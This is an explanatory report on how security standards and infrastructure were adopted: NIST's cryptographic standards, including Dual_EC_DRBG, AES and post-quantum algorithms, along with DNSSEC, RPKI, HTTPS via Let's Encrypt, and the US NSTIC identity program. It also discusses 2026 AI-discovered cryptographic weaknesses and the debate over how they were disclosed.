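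No public document shows that the NSA kept a copy of *d*, but a back door of this kind is dangerous whoever made it. Juniper Networks' firewalls used the same generator with a different constant, and in 2015 the company found unauthorised code in them. Someone had replaced Juniper's constant with their own and could probably read customers' encrypted traffic.

NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review how it made its standards. The panel's members included Ronald Rivest, a designer of RC6, and Steve Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book. In July 2014 the panel urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also asked NIST to keep public records of how it made decisions, to work more with outside cryptographers, and to seek changes to any requirement to consult the NSA that kept it from acting independently. In 2016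 NIST adopted a written process based on openness, balance, transparency, integrity and technical merit. A standing board now reviews its older cryptographic standards, as NIST's *Review of the AES* describes.

### Capture by vendors

A company usually captures a standard to make money from it. The clearest case is Rambus, a chip designer that belonged in the 1990s to the industry group that set memory-chip standards. The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2006 that Rambus had hidden its patent plans from the group while it amended its patent applications to cover the technology under discussion. Once manufacturers were committed to the standard, Rambus demanded royalties. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2008 because the commission had not proved that the group would have chosen something else if it had known. The court did not need to decide whether the concealment had happened.

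Manufacturers notice this kind of capture when they are billed, but users may never learn how a spy agency's back door harmed them, because a back door works only while it goes unnoticed. Dual_EC_DRBG also involved a vendor, but according to Reuters, RSA was paid to spread a design that served the NSA.

The AES rules required submitters to declare any patents they knew of and to allow free worldwide use of their design if it won. An outsider could still come forward later with an unknown patent, so NIST published every candidate and asked for patent claims. Patents were also one reason to choose a single winner, because vendors expected to have to implement every winning design, and each one could bring a new lawsuit. NIST still relies on voluntary disclosure. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, report that nobody has declared a patent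 needed to follow their recommendations, but also that patent holders do not have to answer NIST's calls and that NIST has not searched for patents itself.

### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which websites use to agree on keys and prove their identity. In 2016 NIST asked for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and 69 entries met its requirements. NIST modelled the process on its earlier competitions, including one for hash functions that ended in 2012, but planned to choose several winners because the mathematics was newer and a single choice might fail.

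Some designs lasted for years before someone broke them. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was one of seven finalists in 2021. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM published an attack that recovered a secret key for one small version in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for further study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. The basic idea behind SIKE was more than ten years old, so surviving years of public attack is good evidence of security but not proof.

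NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Their security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST is still looking for other signature schemes, and in October 2024 it cut a separate group of 40 candidates to 14.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published a new quantum attack on lattice problems of this type, which one of its AI models had found. A panel of outside cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack does not break the standards. Each problem consists of *k* blocks of size *n*. For a fixed *k*, the attack takes about *n* to the power of log *n* steps, which grows much more slowly than cryptographers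 had expected. But the standards fix *n* at 256 and increase security by raising *k*, which makes the attack much less effective. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations, but still far too many to be practical.

NIST (2026) reached the same conclusion on 3 December, saying that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to adopt them faster, starting with critical systems. CIRG also wants the transition to continue, but it expects the attack to improve. It advised users to choose the highest security level they can and to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and it asked NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. By contrast, most people at the AES conference in 2000 had wanted a single winner, partly to keep costs down.

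The lattice attack was public, so anyone could check it. Two days later the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The offices did not name the systems, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some of the internet's current encryption, and that the post-quantum standards do not share them.

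The government knows about a weakness and is telling people to change their encryption without saying exactly why, which is close to the problem that NIST and the NSA could not solve in the 1990s. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's statement names no algorithms and does not seem to cover the private discoveries. Outside experts have had to guess from the NSA's guidance, and several suspect that the problem is in elliptic curves. Soghoian also relays a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the labs' cryptography research and proposed that NSA staff get a "first look" at future findings. He wants NIST to speak for the government because many cryptographers do not trust the NSA.

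There are good reasons to delay publishing a weakness until people can protect themselves. But the delay also gives the NSA time to exploit the weakness, and outsiders cannot tell how the agency weighs exploitation against protection. The reforms after 2014 gave the public more say in how NIST chooses an algorithm, but they do not settle who is told first when someone finds a weakness in one.

### Why some standards succeeded

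| Standard | Designer | Who could examine it | Government pressure to use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | IBM, working with the government | Anyone | Weak, since agencies could opt out | Used by banks worldwide |
| Clipper (1993) | NSA | Five invited experts | Export rules and purchases | One full product |
| AES (2001) | Two Belgians | Anyone, with rivals competing | Federal rules | Used worldwide |
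| Dual_EC_DRBG (2006) | NSA | Anyone, after publication | FIPS 140 and a reported payment | Default in one toolkit, later withdrawn |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA (2024) | International teams | Anyone, with rivals competing | Federal deadlines | Transition under way |

Openness fits these results best, but publishing a design was not enough. Dual_EC_DRBG was public, and Shumow and Ferguson explained the problem a year after NIST approved it, yet NIST did not tell people to stop using it until 2013. In the competitions, rival teams had a reason to look for flaws, and a successful attack usually ended a design's chances. Dual_EC_DRBG had no competitors, and NIST did not have to respond to critics of the design.

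The effect of foreign participation is harder to judge, because both competitions were open as well as international. DES spread around the world without any foreign designers. But foreign suspicion badly hurt Clipper, and a Belgian winner made it hard to argue that AES was an American trick. Foreign designers probably helped to win trust abroad.

Government purchasing power and export licences did not get Clipper widely adopted. It cost more than the alternatives and gave its buyers less privacy. Purchasing power may have helped AES, especially after Congress in 2002 stopped agencies from opting out of NIST's standards, but it cannot explain why the designers of Wi-Fi and messaging apps chose AES too. AES was free and fast, and its keys were too long to be cracked by a machine like the one that broke DES.

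Purchasing power helps set the pace. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June 2026 order from President Trump requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 for the rest. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST plans to phase out RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, and NIST now says it will soon publish a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the undisclosed weaknesses, plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

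## Securing internet addresses, routes and websites, 2004 to 2026

Strong encryption is of little use if the computer at the other end belongs to an impostor. Three upgrades to the internet deal with this problem. DNSSEC signs the answers that turn a name such as nasa.gov into a numerical address. RPKI lets networks check who may announce a block of addresses. HTTPS certificates let a browser check that it has reached the site it asked for.

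The US government paid for early work on DNSSEC and RPKI, and ordered its own agencies to use DNSSEC. Let's Encrypt, which made HTTPS certificates free, started with private sponsors. Today HTTPS protects most page loads and RPKI covers most routes, but only about 7% of domains use DNSSEC.

### DNSSEC

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's address book, and an attacker who slips a false answer into it can send visitors to the wrong machine. DNSSEC makes the forgery detectable:

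1. The owner of nasa.gov signs its address records with a private key and publishes the matching public key.
2. The operator of .gov publishes a signed fingerprint of nasa.gov's key.
3. The operators of the root, the level above .gov and .com, publish a signed fingerprint of .gov's key.
4. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users and often belongs to their internet provider, already has the root's public key. It checks each link in the chain and rejects the answer if a signature is wrong or has expired.

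DNSSEC has the same early-adopter problem as signed messages. Resolvers still accept answers from unsigned domains, so DNSSEC protects few people until enough domains are signed and enough resolvers check the signatures.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started a program to spread DNSSEC in 2004. Shinkuro's *DNSSEC Roadmap* (2013), written under contract for the department, gives the goal as having every domain signed and every lookup checked. The department paid for software tools, training and technical research. Route Fifty's *DHS moves to strengthen domain name servers* (2008) reports a contract with Secure64 Software. The sums were small. The department's 2010 budget request included $11 million for a program that covered both DNSSEC and routing, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group.

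According to the same request to Congress, by 2008 the project had finished modifying web browsers and email programs to use DNSSEC. But browser makers decided whether to ship the code the department funded, and five years later Shinkuro's roadmap still listed browser developers among the people the program had to persuade.

### The order to sign .gov

In August 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky presented an attack on DNS that drew attention to its vulnerability. That month the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC. Its memo, *Securing the Federal Government's Domain Name System Infrastructure* (Evans, 2008), set deadlines of January 2009 for .gov itself and December 2009 for the agencies' domains.

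*Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government* (Rose, 2012) reports that the operators of .gov signed it about a month late and that only a fraction of the agencies met their own deadline. Agencies had always run their own DNS, some with their own staff and others through outside companies, and nobody was coordinating them. In April 2011 a council of federal chief information officers set up a team to help. The team trained administrators, and DHS began scanning federal domains and sending weekly reports to administrators and monthly reports to their managers.

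By March 2012, 54% of federal domains had working signatures. Over the same year, monthly errors serious enough to make a resolver reject a domain fell from 72 to 15. Rose credits the monitoring for much of this. The order had been in force more than two years before the monitoring began, so the deadline alone had done little.

CircleID's *Homeland Security Department Was Warned About DNSSEC Key Ownership and Trust Issues* describes a consultant's report warning the department that mistrust of the US government, and disputes over who would own the keys, could block deployment. The Commerce Department finished signing the root in July 2010 with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, and VeriSign, the company that runs .com, according to NTIA's *Commerce Department, ICANN and VeriSign Deploy New Technology* (2010). The organisers published scripts and video of the key ceremonies,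 which let outsiders check what they had done.

### Why companies did not follow

In 2009 NIST hoped that the .gov order would lead contractors and online shops to adopt DNSSEC too. In January 2012, Shinkuro counted 5,933 signed domains among the roughly 100 million in .com. It guessed in its roadmap that signing would become normal for companies in about five years. But APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that 7% of domains had working signatures in 2025 and that resolvers check 36% of lookups.

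One reason is that the order covered the whole chain for agencies but not for companies. It required the operators of .gov to build a way for agencies to submit their key fingerprints. A company has to submit its fingerprints through its registrar, the firm that sold it the domain name, and in 2012 few registrars made this easy. The order also did not apply to government contractors. Shinkuro thought federal contracting rules could be read to cover them, but in 2013 it was still looking for a way to introduce such a requirement.

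Providers also had a reason not to check signatures. In January 2012 NASA made a mistake when it changed its keys, and nasa.gov became unreachable for customers of Comcast, then the only major US provider that checked signatures for all its customers. Rose notes that in such cases users complain on social media and then to their provider, which gets blamed for someone else's mistake. A March 2025 presentation from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reported that some providers were still turning on checks while others, including Altibox in Norway and Telkom in South Africa, were turning them off.

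Signing also creates ongoing work, because owners have to renew signatures before they expire and replace keys from time to time. Replacing the main key also means updating the fingerprint held by the operator of .com, and a timing mistake can take the domain offline. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) argues that this burden is the main obstacle to adoption. In a sample of 905 domains in 12 sectors, it found DNSSEC on 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains, and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. The sample favours prominent organisations, so these figures are a poor guide to the average domain. But the cloud companies have plenty of skilled engineers, and the article suggests that adoption may depend more on whether signing is part of someone's job than on skill.

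Some countries did better by working through registrars, which could sign thousands of domains at a time. The Czech registry also used a subsidy, charging registrars less for signed domains, and they signed 100,000 almost immediately. By May 2012, 36% of the 944,000 Czech domains were signed.

Several country registries, including the Czech and Swiss ones, have since automated the hardest step. The domain's server publishes a signed request to change the fingerprint, and the registry checks it and makes the change. APNIC reports that all these systems work. But .com, which has 159.4 million domains, or 42% of the world's total, cannot use this method until ICANN approves it. Internet engineers published common guidelines for the method in 2026, but .com still lacked approval that August.

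Another recent change may even discourage owners from signing their domains. According to the registrar Realtime Register, the certificate company DigiCert has refused since 3 March 2026 to issue certificates for domains with DNSSEC errors. An owner who signs a domain incorrectly can now be denied a certificate, a risk that owners avoid by not signing.

### RPKI

The internet is made of separate networks that tell each other which addresses they can reach. For most of its history they simply believed each other, so a typing error or an attacker could divert traffic. RPKI, short for Resource Public Key Infrastructure, adds a check:

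1. A regional registry, one of five bodies that allocate addresses, certifies which organisation holds each block.
2. The holder publishes a signed Route Origin Authorization (ROA). It names the network that may announce the block, and limits how small a piece of the block that network may announce separately.
3. Other networks compare the announcements they receive with the published ROAs.
4. They reject announcements that contradict a ROA, and accept those for which no ROA exists.

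This check covers only the network where a route starts, so an attacker can still claim to be a step on the way to the right network. ARIN, the North American registry, now accepts records meant to help check the rest of the path, but holders had created only about 200 of them by April 2026.

The share of routes with a valid ROA has grown quickly. The table covers IPv4, the older type of address. The sources use different monitors, so small differences between rows may not be real.

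| Date | Valid or covered routes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14.4% | LACNIC, the Latin American registry |
| May 2024 | Just over half | NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) |
| February 2026 | 60.3% | APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) |
| April 2026 | 61.7% | Gorman (2026), in *Routing Security Update* |
| July 2026 | 65.6% | Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, which includes newer addresses in its title figure |

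DHS worked with ARIN to build its RPKI system, according to the budget request, and NIST runs a monitor that several of these counts rely on. But the registries did most to make RPKI easy to use. An organisation can run its own certificate system, or it can let ARIN run the system and fill in its ROAs on ARIN's website. Gorman, who works at ARIN, reports that 98% of the 8,403 organisations registered for RPKI there chose the hosted service. New registrations rose from 727 in 2021 to 1,839 in 2025, which Gorman attributes to training, word of mouth and service providers that now require ROAs. However, about 15% of the registered organisations have not created any ROAs.

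A ROA is useful because large networks reject routes that contradict it. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network monitoring company Kentik, finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet because so many major networks reject them. Publishing a ROA therefore gives the holder considerable protection straight away.

A national registry can also raise coverage across a whole country. Between April and July 2026, China's registry, CNNIC, published ROAs for the country's main internet providers, and coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81%. That alone raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%, though South Korea has almost none. Central action can also cause large mistakes, as when an error in North Korea's ROA took down the country's entire internet, which has only four IPv4 routes.

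In February 2026, before the Chinese rollout, coverage was highest in the region of RIPE NCC, which serves Europe and the Middle East, at 74.1%, and lowest in ARIN's region, at 52.5%, according to Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*. In ARIN's region in early 2026, ROAs covered 48.1% of the address space of companies and individuals but only 6.9% of that of government organisations, even though the US government had helped to pay for the system.

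### HTTPS and Let's Encrypt

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and a certificate shows that the website is the right one:

1. The owner of a domain asks a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, and signs a certificate that links the domain name to the applicant's public key.
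3. The site sends this certificate to each visitor's browser and proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The browser checks the authority's signature and warns the visitor if something is wrong.

A certificate does not mean that a site is honest. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that more than half of phishing sites use HTTPS.

Netscape introduced HTTPS in the 1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. In 2015 a one-year certificate for a single domain cost an average of $178 from the five largest sellers, and some charged extra for better cryptography. Administrators often took more than an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work every year or so. About 20% of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them. Lower prices alone did not solve these problems. From 2011 a company called StartCom gave free certificates to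 non-commercial sites, but it charged to cancel them, which became a problem in 2014 when a serious software flaw forced many sites to replace their keys.

Let's Encrypt began as two projects, one at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They merged in 2013 under a new nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), and the service opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free certificates automatically. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random code. The program puts the code at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to confirm that the applicant controls the domain before issuing the certificate. Certificates last 90 days, which encourages owners to automate renewal.

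Automation also kept costs low. Aas and colleagues report that in 2018 ISRG spent about $3 million and received 83% of its funding from corporate sponsors. Public money played a small part at first, although the US National Science Foundation supported the research in the paper. ISRG reports that the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency has since given Let's Encrypt €1 million to prepare for post-quantum cryptography.

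Let's Encrypt still needed browser makers' approval, because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. It can take years for enough devices to recognise a new authority. ISRG considered buying an established one for an estimated $1 million to $8 million, but instead persuaded IdenTrust, an existing authority, to vouch for its certificates. By August 2018 all the major browsers and operating systems had accepted ISRG directly.

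About 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, then built Let's Encrypt into their services, so their customers got HTTPS without doing anything. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. Chrome, Firefox and other browsers had also begun to mark sites without HTTPS as insecure, which gave site owners a reason to switch even if they did not care about encryption.

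Chrome's figures show that 30% to 45% of page loads used HTTPS in 2015 and 72% to 95% in 2019, depending on the platform. In Firefox, the share rose from below 30% to about 80% in about five years and has stayed there since, according to ISRG (2025). In the United States it is close to 95%. ISRG's 2025 annual report puts the starting point higher, at 39%, but the growth is very large by any of these figures. Let's Encrypt now serves 762 million websites.

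It is less clear how much of the growth in HTTPS Let's Encrypt caused. Its founders, who wrote the 2019 paper, credit Let's Encrypt with significant growth. But they also report that its certificates protected only 3.6% of new secure connections in a test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites used other authorities. Let's Encrypt mattered most for small sites, the majority of which had no HTTPS before. The large sites that produce most page loads could already afford certificates, so browser pressure and other security concerns probably explain more of their move to HTTPS.

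Browser makers and certificate authorities are still pushing websites to automate certificate renewal. They have agreed to limit certificate lifetimes to 47 days by 2029, which will make renewal by hand impractical for most sites.

### Which lever worked

| Upgrade | Latest use | Main levers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | 7% of domains signed, 36% of lookups checked (2025) | Mandate and monitoring in .gov, registry discounts in the Czech Republic | Nobody can easily penalise unsigned domains |
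| RPKI | About two-thirds of routes (July 2026) | Hosted services at the registries, filtering and demands from large networks | Some large holders, including governments, lag |
| HTTPS | About 80% of Firefox page loads (2025) | Free automated certificates, browser warnings | Proves control of a domain, not honesty |

Subsidies paid for DNSSEC tools, training and expert staff, and gave RPKI an early start in North America, but neither technology spread widely through subsidies alone. The federal mandate worked only on the domains it covered, and only once someone was checking compliance. The biggest gains came when an intermediary, such as a registry or hosting company, did the work for thousands of others.

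Gatekeepers helped most when they could impose a mild penalty. A browser can mark a site as insecure but still open it, then strengthen the warning as more sites switch to HTTPS. A DNS resolver can't show users a warning, and blocking unsigned domains would cut off 93% of domains.

This comparison cannot prove that DNSSEC would have succeeded with better automation or a stronger gatekeeper, because the three protocols offer different benefits. HTTPS protects against anyone who can watch or alter a connection, while DNSSEC protects only the lookup. HTTPS also reduces the need for DNSSEC, since an attacker who forges an address usually has no valid certificate for the site, and the browser will warn the visitor. Many companies may have decided that DNSSEC was not worth the trouble. The figures are also not directly comparable, because the page-load figure gives more weight to busy sites, while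 the 7% counts every domain equally.

Free certificates and browser warnings also arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the DHS program. It may have helped get the root signed sooner, and without a signed root, resolvers would have had no complete chain to check, even for the Czech domains.

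## The US trusted identities program, 2011 to 2018

HTTPS certificates identify websites, but the sites need another way to identify their visitors. In 2011 most sites used passwords, and the average person needed ten of them for a day online, according to a British study cited in NIST's *WHOA-OH! WE’RE HALFWAY THERE! Happy NSTICiversary!* (2016). That April the White House published the National Strategy for Trusted Identities in Cyberspace (NSTIC), a ten-year plan to let people log in to many unrelated sites with a strong credential of their choice. NIST ran the program, which put about $50 million into pilot projects. NIST's funding for the group that wrote the program's rules ended in 2018, and in 2021 the program's first director said it was time to give up on the idea.

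### Government seeds, industry leads

The plan relied on federated identity, in which one organisation vouches for a user to others:

1. An identity provider, such as a bank, checks who a person is and gives her a way to log in.
2. She visits a website that someone else runs and chooses to log in with that provider.
3. The website sends her to the provider, which checks that it is really her.
4. The provider sends the website a signed confirmation, and the website lets her in.

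The website is the relying party. Step 1 is identity proofing, which links an account to a real person. Step 3 is authentication, which checks that the same person has come back. The strategy also included attribute providers, which confirm a single fact, such as someone's age or military service.

Many sites already accepted logins from Google or Facebook, but those companies did not check who their users were. Some people also did not want a single company between them and the sites they used. In 2001 the privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Microsoft's Passport login service, according to EPIC's background page *National Strategy for Trusted Identities in Cyberspace (NSTIC)*. The commission made Microsoft add privacy protections and accept outside reviews for 20 years.

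NSTIC aimed for a market with many competing providers. The strategy made the private sector the "primary developer, implementer, owner, and operator" of the system. Private accreditors would check providers against a common trust framework and award a "trustmark" to those that passed. Joining would be voluntary, and there would be no central database. The government would pay for early projects, bring rival companies together and use the credentials itself. In 2015 Mike Garcia, then the program's acting director, told SecureIDNews that the government could not hand out credentials to 300 million people, so "we want to make the market move on its own".

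EPIC thought leaving the system to industry created a gap in the law, because the federal Privacy Act protects records the government holds and would not cover databases that companies ran. EPIC also pointed out that a stolen shared credential could open many accounts, while a stolen password usually opens one. NIST did not adopt EPIC's request for privacy legislation, but it adopted many of its other suggestions, including a privacy committee.

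NIST paid for pilot projects, funded the Identity Ecosystem Steering Group (IDESG) to write the trust framework, and worked with other agencies on Connect.Gov, which would let people use private credentials on federal websites.

### Choosing the pilots

In the first round, in 2012, 186 applicants each sent NIST a short application of up to four pages. NIST asked 27 of them for a full application, with a technical proposal of up to 25 pages, a detailed budget and letters of support from partners. SecureIDNews' *NIST awards $9 million to five for NSTIC pilots* (2012) reports that five won awards, worth $9 million in total. The next two rounds drew 63 and 40 short applications and led to five and three awards. The White House budget office also paid for two state projects, chosen from six applicants.

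The awards were cooperative agreements, so NIST stayed involved in the projects. Each team had to explain its design at the start, and NIST reviewed its progress every quarter. Once a year, NIST used the results to decide whether to keep funding the project. Megas and colleagues write that some projects got several years of funding, while others had to change their scope or were no longer worth continuing. NIST and one recipient, Exponent, agreed to end Exponent's project after a partner company changed its strategy.

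By early 2015 NIST had awarded about $30 million to 15 pilots. Three more awards that September brought the total to over $34 million, according to Biometric Update's *NIST issues $3.7M to MorphoTrust, HealthIDx and Galois in identity pilot program*. NIST's *Citius, Altius, Fortius* lists the last six awards, made in August 2016, which total $15.6 million. That makes about $50 million for 24 projects, not counting the steering group's grants.

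The table shows what some of them achieved. The Michigan figure comes from NIST's anniversary post, the GSMA result from SecureIDNews' *Has NSTIC created the framework for digital ID?* (2015), and the other results from Megas and colleagues.

| Recipient | Project | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet2, a university network | Multi-factor login, which asks for more than a password, at three universities | Over 140 universities began using some form of it |
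| AAMVA, the association of motor vehicle agencies | Link a Google or Facebook login to a driving licence check | Helped prompt a 2015 identity law in Virginia |
| Daon | Login by face or voice | Trials with AARP and Purdue University |
| PRIVO | Let parents approve what websites learn about their children | 247,000 accounts (self-reported) |
| TSCP, an aerospace and defense group | Use a work credential to open a retirement account | Worked in a trial with Fidelity, but large financial firms were hard to win over |
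| Georgia Tech | Break trust rules into small reusable parts | Over 90 marks issued to organisations in a law enforcement network |
| State of Michigan | Check the identity of benefit applicants online | Over 800,000 people |
| GSMA, the mobile phone industry body | A common login from four US networks | Nothing to report after ten months |

The university project is probably the best evidence for seed funding. NIST paid for multi-factor login at three universities and for a forum where others could share their experience, and many more then adopted multi-factor login with their own money. But this was an easier problem than the one NSTIC set out to solve, because each university could protect its own accounts whether or not others joined.

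NIST usually measured the program by the number of people its pilots had "impacted". This rose from 3.8 million in April 2016 to 7.4 million by March 2017, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to measure benefits of five identity management pilots*. The later figure is about 2.5% of Garcia's 300 million. It also includes people like the Michigan benefit applicants, who proved their identity to one state but did not necessarily get a credential they could use elsewhere.

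### What relying parties wanted

The 2015 review by Megas and colleagues, who were NIST staff and a contractor, explains why so few websites joined. It combines the pilots' experiences to protect business secrets, so readers cannot check individual cases. But its unflattering findings are fairly credible, because the program's own office had little reason to exaggerate how hard the credentials were to sell.

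Most organisations had never heard of federated identity, so the pilots had to explain the idea before they could sell a product, and sales took much longer than expected. Relying parties were more interested in revenue than in security or privacy. They worried that an unfamiliar login would put customers off and wanted to keep control of how customers used their sites. Pilots did better when they could offer relying parties new customers or show that logging in would become easier.

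Large companies were the hardest to persuade. Some said they had the resources to "do things themselves", and some feared that competitors could learn who their customers were. Their reluctance was a serious problem for the plan, because the sites with the most users could have made a credential useful to everyone else.

Many relying parties also ran their sites on commercial software with its own login system. Even after one of them agreed to accept outside credentials, the pilot team had to persuade the software vendor to change its product, which often needed approval from the vendor's senior managers.

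Federal certification rules caused different problems. They were designed for a single provider that did both identity proofing and authentication, but pilots often split these jobs between companies. For example, a bank might want an outside firm to handle logins but still check customers' identities itself, partly because the law required it to know its customers. The scheme did not fully allow for such modular products. Its encryption rules also suited phones poorly, because a FIPS 140 certificate covered only certain versions of a phone's operating system, and people usually update soon after a new version comes out.

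Interoperability was also limited. The pilots mostly used the same technical protocols, so their systems could exchange messages, but a message is useful only if the recipient trusts the checks behind it. If one hospital checked a patient's identity and linked the result to her existing login, a second hospital might still make her repeat the checks. There was no common way to compare risks across industries, or to rate the strength of a login that combined, for example, a fingerprint with a one-time code.

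The missing standards were slow to arrive. For example, some pilots checked identities by asking questions drawn from a person's credit and address history, but nobody could tell them how often these questions rejected honest people or accepted impostors. In March 2014 the pilots asked IDESG to find an organisation that would write a standard for measuring these errors. A year later IDESG had not found one that met its criteria, and it asked the pilots for more supporting material.

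### ID.me

The most successful pilot, ID.me, avoided many of these problems. It began as TroopID, a service that let American soldiers, veterans and their families prove their military status online to get discounts. It later added emergency workers, students and teachers. Retailers had an obvious reason to use the service, because it let them offer veterans discounts without examining their military papers.

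The figures that the company gave NIST in early 2015 show fast growth:

- Close to one million people had used its credentials to get discounts and benefits.
- Its membership had more than tripled during the pilot, with 500,000 new members.
- The number of relying parties had risen by 167%, and more than 200 businesses accepted its credentials.

These figures appear inconsistent. If 500,000 new members more than tripled the total, the company had fewer than 750,000 members after that growth. The one million figure may come from a later date or from a different way of counting people.

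The best-known evidence about revenue is also weak. A case study of Under Armour, a sportswear company, found that ID.me increased revenue from military customers and emergency workers by more than 30%, and that 70% of the people who used ID.me at checkout were new customers. ID.me sponsored the study, and the discounts would probably have attracted new customers whatever login the shop used. NIST repeated the 30% figure in its anniversary post without mentioning the sponsorship.

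NIST gave ID.me another $3.75 million in 2016, the largest of that year's awards, for projects with the city of Austin and the state of Maine. In August 2018 the company announced that it was the first provider approved under NIST's new identity guidelines. In the announcement, the head of the certifying body called this a "competitive advantage". ID.me outlasted the program, and its success supports the view that a credential should start with a group that businesses already want to reach. Its growth is weaker evidence that a general login could have spread the same way, since most people have no status that earns them a discount.

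### The steering group

IDESG began work in August 2012 with about $2.5 million from NIST for a secretariat (NIST 2012). Defense Daily reported that the government had handed implementation of the strategy to the group. Brett McDowell of PayPal chaired its management council, and Jeremy Grant, who ran the program at NIST, was vice chair. By 2015 the group had 240 organisations and 120 individuals as members.

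The group was supposed to become independent quickly. A NIST blog post, *The Identity Ecosystem Emerges*, describes the plans the group made at a 2013 meeting. That year it would set up an accreditation program and apply the program to at least two of the pilots. In 2014 it would stop depending on NIST and finance itself.

Neither plan met its schedule. The group published its baseline requirements, which covered privacy, security, interoperability and ease of use, only in 2015. It opened a public registry in June 2016, but companies assessed themselves. A company compared its practices with the requirements and sent a completed form to IDESG, which could ask questions before publishing the entry. According to NIST's *The IDEF Registry*, listing was free and open to companies that met only some of the requirements.

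The registry was much weaker than the scheme in the 2011 strategy, under which accreditors would have decided who deserved a trustmark. A relying party that did not know a provider would have had little reason to trust the provider's description of itself. Dropping outside audits saved money but removed most of the value of being listed.

Few organisations joined the registry at the start. NIST named DigiCert, PRIVO, Tozny and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County as early listings, while Biometric Update's *Identity Ecosystem Steering Group launches registry for trusted identities* named MorphoTrust instead of the university. Of these five organisations, two, PRIVO and MorphoTrust, had received pilot grants.

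In January 2018 IDESG was still trying to attract more organisations to its registry. It made an agreement with the Kantara Initiative, a nonprofit that certifies identity providers, so that companies with Kantara's approval could skip the requirements they had already met. IDESG (2018) expected this to cut these companies' work by nearly two-thirds. Its announcement did not include the number of organisations in the registry.

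The NIST grants ended that year. SecureIDNews' *IDESG absorbed into Kantara Initiative* (2018) reported in June that the group, then almost six years old, had been "scrambling to chart its future course". Kantara took over its documents, committees and members, and the two organisations planned to dissolve IDESG by the end of the year. IDESG's president, Mark DiFraia, said in the joint announcement that the next step was to "take the message to the street and drive the adoption" of its work.

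Kantara is still active. In March 2026 it agreed to audit organisations in a testing program for login software (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF sets the stage for independent oversight of conformance testing*, 2026). But Kantara was already operating in 2011, so its survival is not evidence that NSTIC's funding created a lasting institution.

### Connect.Gov

Relying parties were waiting for others to go first. The federal government, with its many websites and millions of users, could have done so, and NIST agreed in a blog post that the government would have to "eat its own dog food".

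Connect.Gov, originally the Federal Cloud Credential Exchange, was a hub between agencies and private identity providers. Each agency would connect to the hub once instead of making a separate arrangement with every provider. Someone with a suitable login could then use it at several agencies. Such a hub can also prevent providers from seeing which agencies their customers visit, and agencies from seeing which provider a customer uses.

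The US Postal Service started the project in 2013. It hired SecureKey, which ran a similar service in Canada that let people use their bank logins on government sites. Verizon and ID.me supplied credentials. The pilot began in November 2014, a month after President Obama ordered agencies to strengthen the logins that protect citizens' personal data. FCW (2016) gives the order's deadline as 17 April 2016.

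In March 2015 Grant expected the hub to demonstrate the value of the whole strategy. He wrote on leaving NIST that a veteran would be able to use the same credential at the Department of Veterans Affairs, the State Department and other agencies. SecureIDNews' *Grant reflects as NSTIC turns four* (2015) quotes him as saying that the president's order would require other agencies to connect too.

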